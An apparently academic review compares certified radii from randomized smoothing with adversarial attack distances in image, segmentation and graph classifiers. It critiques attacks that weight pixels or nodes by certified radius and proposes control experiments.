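| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 66% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 54% | 54% |

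The two attacks agreed with each other 94% of the time, but smoothing's results differed noticeably from those of either attack. On CIFAR-100's 100 classes, smoothing's agreement with the attacks was barely better than chance. One reason may be that each class has only 100 test images, so its average distance is less certain.

Some differences between groups were large enough for all the methods to detect. On UTKFace, where the networks predicted a person's age group, both kinds of measurement showed more robustness for children up to 15 and for people whom the dataset labels Asian, and less for people aged 40 to 60 and for people labelled Black.

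Nanda and colleagues warn against giving the comparison much weight, because smoothing changes the model being measured. They also used ordinarily trained networks, and smoothing such a network can stop it from predicting some classes at all. Misclassified images count as zero in the scores, so a group's smoothing score may partly reflect whether the smoothed network still predicts that group's label. Agreement across groups also doesn't show that the two measures agree on individual images.

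### How often the clean label survives noise

Han and colleagues concentrate on noise robustness. Their average-case robustness is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the same label as the clean input. The fixed-label formula from the discussion of large noise uses this same probability, so at a given σ, ranking images by the probability or by the formula gives the same order.

The sampled estimate of the probability settled only after about 10,000 noisy copies per image, so Han and colleagues developed faster estimators. The Taylor estimator approximates the distance to each rival class's boundary, in units of σ, by dividing the gap between the top score and the rival's score by σ times the length of the gap's gradient. It then calculates the probability that noise crosses none of these boundaries. It cannot add up the probabilities of crossing each one, because the same noise may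 cross several.

Their other main estimator replaces the gaps and gradients at the clean image with averages over about five noisy copies. It is more accurate because the averages describe the network over the whole region that the noise reaches. For 50 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1, sampling took 35 seconds on a graphics processor, the averaging estimator 2 seconds and the Taylor estimator less than 1 second.

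Both estimators became less accurate as σ grew, but they stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks that Han and colleagues trained to have small gradients. This suggests that such training makes boundaries flatter over the distances that noise covers, which should also bring R closer to d. However, Han and colleagues do not compare any of their estimates with the distance to an adversarial example.

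They do compare average-case robustness with softmax confidence. The two were not strongly correlated for an ordinary network. The correlation rose as training reduced the gradients, but it was only mild even for the most robust networks. This matters when choosing between hard-label and soft smoothing. At small σ, soft smoothing ranks images by confidence, whereas hard-label smoothing at any σ ranks them by how often the label stays the same under noise. For an ordinary network, a soft ranking at small σ may therefore differ greatly from a hard-label ranking at a typical σ.

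Han and colleagues also report that a small network could learn to tell images with high average-case robustness from those with low. On CIFAR-10, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 58% when it had to separate high-confidence from low-confidence images. Images with high average-case robustness tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background. The measure is therefore related to visible features of an image, but this is not evidence that it ranks images correctly by d, since an image with strong contrast may still have an error close by.

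Few researchers have measured both noise robustness and adversarial distance on the same inputs, perhaps because they treat the two as separate problems. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes finding the largest radius free of errors from estimating how often random perturbations cause errors. Researchers use standard attacks to evaluate the first, but Zhao reported that no benchmark existed for the second.

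### Logit margins and soft smoothing

The most detailed evidence on ranking individual images by base radius comes from work without smoothing. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margin, the gap between a network's two highest raw scores, with the distance to the nearest error. They estimated that distance with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without limiting the perturbation's size. Nearly all the networks had adversarial training or a related defence.

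| Dataset | How they measured distance | Networks | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change to any pixel value | 19 | 0.28 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest change to any pixel value | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| ImageNet | Largest change to any pixel value | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |

The last row is the most relevant here because d is a Euclidean distance. If there are no ties, its values mean that the logit margin orders between 83% and 90% of pairs correctly. A cut-off on the margin that catches 95% of the images with an error within 0.5 would also wrongly flag between 6% and 22% of the robust images, depending on the network.

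Two CIFAR-10 networks did much worse than the rest, with tau at 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that directly push the decision boundary away from the training images, so even a method that aims to increase d can weaken the link between d and the network's scores. For each of these networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network to predict d using the first network's internal features, which raised tau to 0.57 and 0.62. The features therefore contained some information about distance that the scores did not preserve.

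To check FAB, they compared the share of correctly classified images with distances above 8/255 to the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The check supports the distances near 8/255 but does not test the order of images on the same side of that threshold.

These results are relevant to soft smoothing because, as σ shrinks to zero, soft smoothing ranks images by the network's top confidence. With two classes, that confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit margin. This increases with m, so confidence and margin rank images in the same order. If a two-class network's logit margins rank images well by base radius, soft smoothing at small σ would too.

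With K classes, the confidence s depends on the other scores too, but the margin limits it on both sides:

1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ s ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The lower limit applies when all the rivals have the same score, and the upper limit when only one rival matters. So two images keep the same order whenever their margins differ by more than ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. Images with closer margins can change order. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the cut-off that detected 95% of the non-robust images was a margin between about 1 and 3, so the guarantee covers few pairs of non-robust images. Confidence may still rank most of them correctly, but Ngnawé and colleagues measured the logit margin, so their values of tau do not necessarily apply to confidence.

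For adversarially trained networks, soft smoothing with little noise could therefore rank inputs reasonably well by base radius. This would be because training tied the scores to distance, not because the certified radius approaches d. Qu and colleagues' Remark 3 gives a different reason that does not involve training. The evidence does not apply to ordinary networks, since nearly every image has an error close by, and it does not cover hard-label smoothing at the usual noise levels. One also cannot combine it with the correlations that Han and colleagues report to infer a further correlation, because those come from different networks, and two measures can each correlate with a third without correlating strongly with each other.

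### A direct measurement of the ranking

None of these experiments gives a rank correlation between certified radii and attack distances for individual images. It would not be difficult to measure one by running an attack and a smoothing certificate on the same images, with a fixed base classifier f, and computing Kendall's tau. A study should report tau separately for networks with ordinary, noise and adversarial training.

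The images should come from the test set, because radii on training images would be misleadingly large. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. About 500 images would be enough for a first answer, since the standard error of tau would be about 0.03 if the two measures were unrelated. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, certifying 500 images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes about two hours per noise level.

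Measuring the distance requires an attack that minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation and accepts any new label. The attack should start from f's label for the clean image, even if that label is wrong. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image would miss fewer errors.

The study should compute certified radii at several values of σ, because the order of the radii can change with σ. It should use the same number of noisy copies for every image. If f is a network with a denoiser in front, the denoiser's setting must stay fixed as σ changes, or d will change too. The main analysis should use the fixed-label formula, which keeps every image in the comparison. A separate analysis could cover only the images on which f and g agree and report the share on which they don't. Without that share, readers couldn't tell whether a high tau at large σ described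 only a small and unusually robust part of the test set.

Ties need attention as well. In one of the noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues tested at σ = 0.1, only about 40% of test images had an error rate of 0.1% or more. With 1,000 copies, many of the others would show no errors and receive the same radius. The usual correction is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

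C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second measures. Tau-b only partially corrects for ties. If 13% of pairs have tied certified radii and none have tied attack distances, tau-b can reach at most 0.93, so the study should also report how many pairs are tied.

Ranking images by their 1% noise level would avoid most ties, because each image is then measured at a σ where errors are common enough to count. For a flat boundary, 10,000 noisy copies of an image at the right σ determine this level to within about 1.6%. The study should use the lowest σ that gives 1% errors, because the error rate can fall again at higher noise. Comparing the ranking of images by this level with the ranking at a fixed σ would show how much of the agreement that Ford and colleagues found depends on choosing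 σ for each image.

Attack distances are upper bounds on d, and their errors can also change the ranking if the attack overshoots more on some images than on others. Suppose two images have base radii of 0.40 and 0.50, and the attack overshoots by 30% only on the first. The measured distances are then 0.52 and 0.50, which reverses the order, whereas a 30% overshoot on every image would preserve it. A low tau could therefore come from the attack instead of the certificate. Computing tau between two different attacks would give some idea of the problem, though both might miss the same nearby adversarial example. On small networks, exact verification could replace the attack and remove this uncertainty.

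Poor accuracy in noise can also reveal that an attack has failed. Ford and colleagues tested six published ImageNet defences that had appeared to resist attacks only because they made the gradients useless to the attacker. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a study of the ranking should strengthen the attack on all images rather than discard those whose attack distance seems too long for their certified radius, because discarding them would build the expected correlation into the data.

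If f and g agree on an image and the attack finds an error closer than the estimated certified radius, then R exceeds d for that image, apart from the small chance that the sampling bound failed. This holds regardless of the attack's quality, so the share of such images is a lower bound on how often R overstates the base classifier's robustness.

The study should also compute tau for the logit margin on the same images, since the margin needs one run of the network and a certificate needs up to 100,000. For adversarially trained networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found a tau of 0.66 to 0.80 between the logit margin and Euclidean distances. A certified radius would have to rank inputs better than that on these networks to justify the extra runs.

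## Attacks that rely on the ranking

Two published attacks use certified radii to choose which predictions to concentrate on, so their success is an indirect test of the ranking. If predictions with small radii are the easiest to change, an attack that favours them should change more predictions than one that treats all predictions alike.

### Weighting pixels by certified radius

A segmentation model's label for one pixel depends on the whole image, so each pixel has its own base radius for changes anywhere in the image. An attacker tries to make the model mislabel as many pixels as possible by adding one perturbation of limited size to the image. The usual attack increases the loss averaged over all pixels. Qu and colleagues multiply each pixel's loss by a weight that falls as its certified radius rises, so that less of the perturbation goes to pixels that seem hard to change. Because the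 certified radii come from the smoothed model and the loss comes from the base model, the method depends on the link between the two models' radii in Remark 3.

The table shows the share of pixels that three models label correctly, before and after Euclidean perturbations of length 1.5.

| Dataset | No attack | Unweighted attack | Radius-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 94.4% | 39.7% | 30.9% |
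| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 95.2% | 58.1% | 50.7% |
| ADE20K (varied scenes) | 79.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% |

Qu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13.9% over the unweighted attack across all their models, datasets and kinds of perturbation. A relative gain depends on the baseline, so the same result can be expressed as different percentages. On Pascal VOC, accuracy was 22% lower under the weighted attack than under the unweighted one, and the drop in accuracy was 16% larger.

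They also tried radii from CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. CLEVER samples gradients near an input to estimate how fast the model's scores can change, and derives a radius for the base model without smoothing it. On Pascal VOC, weights based on CLEVER's radii reduced accuracy to 35.4%, which is between the results with smoothing radii and with no weights. With far fewer samples, the radii were very inaccurate and accuracy was 41.6%, so the attack was weaker than with no weights.

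These results fit the idea that a better ranking makes a better attack, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the weights depend on the size of the radii as well as their order. With other settings of the weight formula, the same smoothing radii gave accuracies from 28.3% to 38.1% on Pascal VOC, a range that includes CLEVER's 35.4%. CLEVER also ran with 320 samples per class instead of its usual 51,200, so its result may understate how effective the attack could be with accurate estimates of the base radius.

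For ten images, Qu and colleagues show that most of the weighted attack's perturbation falls on pixels with small radii, while most of the unweighted attack's falls on pixels with large radii. They take this as confirmation that the radii guide the attack well, but the weights push the perturbation toward pixels with small radii whether or not the radii rank the pixels correctly.

The method brought no gain in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants every pixel to receive one chosen label. It succeeded on 95.3% of pixels, compared with 96.5% for an existing targeted attack. Qu and colleagues explain that a small radius means a pixel is easy to change to some wrong label, but not necessarily to the one the attacker chose. This explanation is sensible, but there was also little room for a gain because both attacks succeeded on more than 95% of pixels.

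### How much the weights vary

The published weight for a pixel with certified radius R is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(aR + b))

with a = 2 and b = −4 by default. Qu and colleagues compute R by soft smoothing, with σ = 0.001 and 8 noisy copies. With so little noise, the ranking is close to one by the model's top confidence, as the small-noise limit for soft smoothing implies. If the model is roughly linear nearby, typical noise changes the gap between two scores by only about 1/1,500 as much as the most effective perturbation of length 1.5. The number of noisy copies made little difference to the attack, as one would expect if all the copies gave nearly the same scores.

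The formula also makes the weights almost equal if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table compares the published radius with one that leaves out the factor σ.

| Top confidence | R at σ = 0.001 | Weight | R without σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.0013 | 0.982 | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0023 | 0.982 | 2.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.0031 | 0.982 | 3.09 | 0.10 |

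The one exception is a confidence so high that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. In single precision, this happens when the other labels' confidences add up to less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The radius is then infinite and the weight is zero, so the formula excludes the most confident pixels and treats the rest alike.

Neither case matches the published results. The Euclidean attack divides the gradient by its length at each step, so multiplying every weight by the same number has no effect. Nearly equal weights should therefore reproduce the unweighted accuracy of 39.7% on Pascal VOC at every setting of a and b. The switch might give a different accuracy, but that accuracy should also hardly depend on a or b. Yet changing a from 1 to 2, with b = −4, lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 30.9%.

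The radii in the experiments were therefore probably much larger than the formula gives at the stated settings. A missing factor of σ or a different scale for pixel values could explain this. Either would change the spread of the weights but not the order of the pixels, which would still be close to their order by confidence. The code that Qu and colleagues released should show the cause.

The effect of σ is also hard to interpret. Qu and colleagues found that the attack performs steadily over a range of small σ and worse above it. More noise can disrupt a model that never saw noise in training, although one might expect it to help because soft radii approach the base radius as σ grows in the flat-boundary example. Also, with a and b fixed, changing σ changes both the ranking and the spread of the weights.

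### Pixels that are already wrong

The gain may come mostly from directing the attack to pixels that are still classified correctly, and little from finding vulnerable pixels. Qu and colleagues update the weights during the attack, computing each pixel's radius from the highest class score on the partly perturbed image, whether or not that class is correct. A pixel that is already confidently misclassified therefore gets a large radius and a small weight.

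This side effect is important because of the loss. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss changes with the score gap at a rate of one minus the confidence in the true label. This rate is only 0.01 for a pixel that is right with confidence 0.99, so such pixels already have little effect on the unweighted attack. The rate is 0.99 for a pixel that is wrong with the same confidence. The radius formula gives both pixels the same weight, but if their score gaps are equally sensitive to the image, reducing that weight changes the attack's direction 99 times as much for the wrong pixel.

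Other researchers improved attacks by giving less weight to misclassified pixels, without computing any radius. *SegPGD* (2022) reports that these pixels dominate the loss in the ordinary attack. Its attack gives more weight to correctly classified pixels in the early steps and causes more misclassifications in the same number of steps. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) explains that the weights gradually even out so that misclassified pixels do not return to the right label.

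*CosPGD* (2023) weights each pixel by how closely its scores match the true label. It gives the most weight to pixels that are confidently right and the least to pixels that are confidently wrong, whereas radius weighting gives the least weight to both. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes CosPGD as the state of the art for tasks with a prediction at every pixel, so a strong attack does not need to favour uncertain pixels.

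The most direct follow-up is by Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They took the code of Qu and colleagues and replaced the radius weights with a simple rule, which ignores any pixel that is wrong with a confidence of at least 75%. On Pascal VOC, the share of wrong pixels rose considerably:

| Limit on the perturbation | Radius weights | Ignoring confidently wrong pixels |
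|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of 1 | 59.9% | 86.5% |
| Change of 0.004 to any value | 82.5% | 99.7% |

The simple rule treats all the remaining pixels alike, so it beats the radius weights without ranking pixels by vulnerability. However, the comparison does not include an unweighted attack, so it does not measure how much of the radius weights' gain came from pixels that were already misclassified.

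In other attacks, Maag and Fischer gave more weight to pixels with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the labels. This worked less well than ignoring confidently wrong pixels, and doing both worked no better than only ignoring those pixels. Entropy and certified radius are different measures, but at σ = 0.001 both depend almost entirely on the model's confidence scores.

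### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control would weight pixels by confidence alone. It would use the same weights as the radius method, to keep their spread the same, but reassign them in order of the base model's top confidence on the current image. If the attack did equally well with this control, smoothing would not have improved it.

Another control would shuffle the weights among the pixels that are still classified correctly and leave the weights of the misclassified pixels unchanged. If the gain remained, the order of the vulnerable pixels would not matter, and the gain would come from the pixels already misclassified. If the gain disappeared, the order would matter, though confidence might still explain why.

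A correct ranking may not produce a better attack, because the same perturbation applies to all pixels. Suppose an attack can move the image by at most 1 in either direction along a line. Pixel A's label changes after a move of 0.5 to the right, and the labels of pixels B and C change after a move of 0.8 to the left. An attack that targets the pixel with the smallest base radius moves right and changes one label, while an attack that ignores the ranking could move left and change two. A wrong ranking can also help if it happens to favour pixels whose labels change under the same perturbation.

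The direct measurement of Kendall's tau proposed for images would also work for pixels, using a few hundred random pixels from each of several images.

### Larger Euclidean radii and other norms

Qu and colleagues also use Euclidean radii to guide attacks that are limited by the largest change to any value (the maximum norm) or by the sum of the absolute changes (the sum norm). They justify this in Remark 2 by asserting that a pixel with a larger Euclidean certified radius also has a larger radius in the other two norms.

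Flat boundaries in two dimensions provide a counterexample. In the maximum norm, the distance from x to the boundary w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the sum norm, the divisor is the largest absolute weight. An axis-aligned boundary depends on one coordinate, while a diagonal one depends equally on both.

| Boundary | Euclidean distance | Maximum norm | Sum norm |
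|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Axis-aligned | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The diagonal boundary is the second nearest in Euclidean distance, the nearest in the maximum norm and the farthest in the sum norm. With two classes and a flat boundary between them, smoothing doesn't change any labels and the certified radius R equals the Euclidean distance to the boundary, so the counterexample applies to both the base and smoothed models.

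The inequalities that Qu and colleagues cite limit how large a pixel's radii in other norms can be, but they do not determine how pixels rank by those radii. In n dimensions, a Euclidean distance of d can correspond to any maximum-norm distance from d/√n to d. For a colour image of 473 by 473 pixels, √n is about 819, so one pixel could have a Euclidean radius hundreds of times larger than another's but a smaller maximum-norm radius.

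The remark holds for guarantees derived from R alone. If no perturbation of Euclidean length below R can change the smoothed label, then neither can one whose largest change is below R/√n or whose absolute changes add up to less than R. These converted radii rank the pixels in the same order as R because the conversion factor is the same for every pixel. But they are only lower bounds on the true radii, which are what the remark concerns.

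The weighted attack nevertheless beat the unweighted one in all three norms. For example, with changes of at most 0.004 per value, the relative gain on an ADE20K model was 12.7%. If the weights work through confidence or through pixels that are already misclassified, we would expect gains in every norm, since neither depends on how the attacker measures distance.

### Certified perturbation sizes in graphs

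*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) applies the same idea to graph neural networks. These models label the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation graph, partly from the links (edges) between them. The attacker adds or deletes edges to make as many labels wrong as possible.

A node's certified perturbation size is the number of edges an attacker can add or delete, anywhere in the graph, without changing the smoothed classifier's label for that node. It is a whole number, so many nodes can tie. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy graphs, in which each pair of nodes stays linked or unlinked with probability 0.999 and switches otherwise. Wang and colleagues give each node a weight of 1/(1 + exp(aK)), where K is its certified perturbation size and a is 1 by default.

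The table gives the model's accuracy after each of four attacks on Cora, a citation graph with 2,485 nodes and 5,429 edges, with different ways of weighting the nodes. Two of the attacks change the graph after training (evasion) and two change it before training (poisoning). The attacker could change a number of edges equal to 20% of those in the graph.

| Attack | No weights | Random weights | Fewer links, more weight | Certified size | Reported relative gain |
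|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-PGD (evasion) | 74% | 77% | 72% | 70% | 5.6% |
| CE-PGD (evasion) | 71% | 75% | 70% | 66% | 7.0% |
| Minmax (poisoning) | 62% | 65% | 61% | 55% | 12.2% |
| MetaTrain (poisoning) | 68% | 72% | 66% | 62% | 10.3% |

This experiment is better controlled than the one on segmentation because it includes a comparison with other weights. Random weights weakened every attack, so uneven weights alone do not explain the gain. But Wang and colleagues did not test weights based on the base model's confidence, or a rule that ignores nodes already misclassified, so the same alternative explanations remain possible.

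It is also unclear whether the stated settings can support the certified sizes. A base classifier that returns a label only when one particular pair of nodes keeps its status will return that label on 99.9% of noisy graphs, but on only 0.1% if the attacker changes that pair. A vote share of 99.9% therefore cannot certify even one edge, and with two classes the required share is about 99.95%. Wang and colleagues use 200 noisy graphs for evasion and 20 for poisoning, with 90% confidence, so even a unanimous vote gives lower bounds on the vote share of only 98.9% and 89.1%.

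By this calculation, every node has a certified size of zero and a weight of one half. Yet Wang and colleagues plot nodes with different certified sizes, so their experiments probably differed from the stated settings. Their tests of a don't settle whether they did. Changing a from 0.5 to 2 moved accuracy by at most two percentage points, which equal weights would also explain, because a node with K = 0 has a weight of one half for any a. Halving every weight also halves the gradient in the two evasion attacks, so an unweighted attack with half the step size would be a useful control.

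Wang and colleagues don't justify moving from the smoothed classifier to the base classifier. They describe a node with a larger certified size as more robust, then apply the weights to the base classifier's loss. The small-noise reasoning of Remark 3 would not obviously justify this step, because reversing 0.1% of Cora's 3.1 million node pairs adds about 3,100 false edges, more than half the number of real ones. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020), the source of their certificate, describes the extreme case in which the noise keeps each pair's status with probability one half. The noisy graphs then contain no information about the original edges, so no change to those edges can affect the smoothed label. The certificate is unlimited, but the base classifier may still be easy to attack.

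The attack by Cullen and colleagues avoids this problem because it certifies and attacks the same smoothed classifier. They report that it produced the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation length by more than 10%. Certificates can therefore help an attacker even if the smoothed classifier's robustness is unrelated to the base classifier's.
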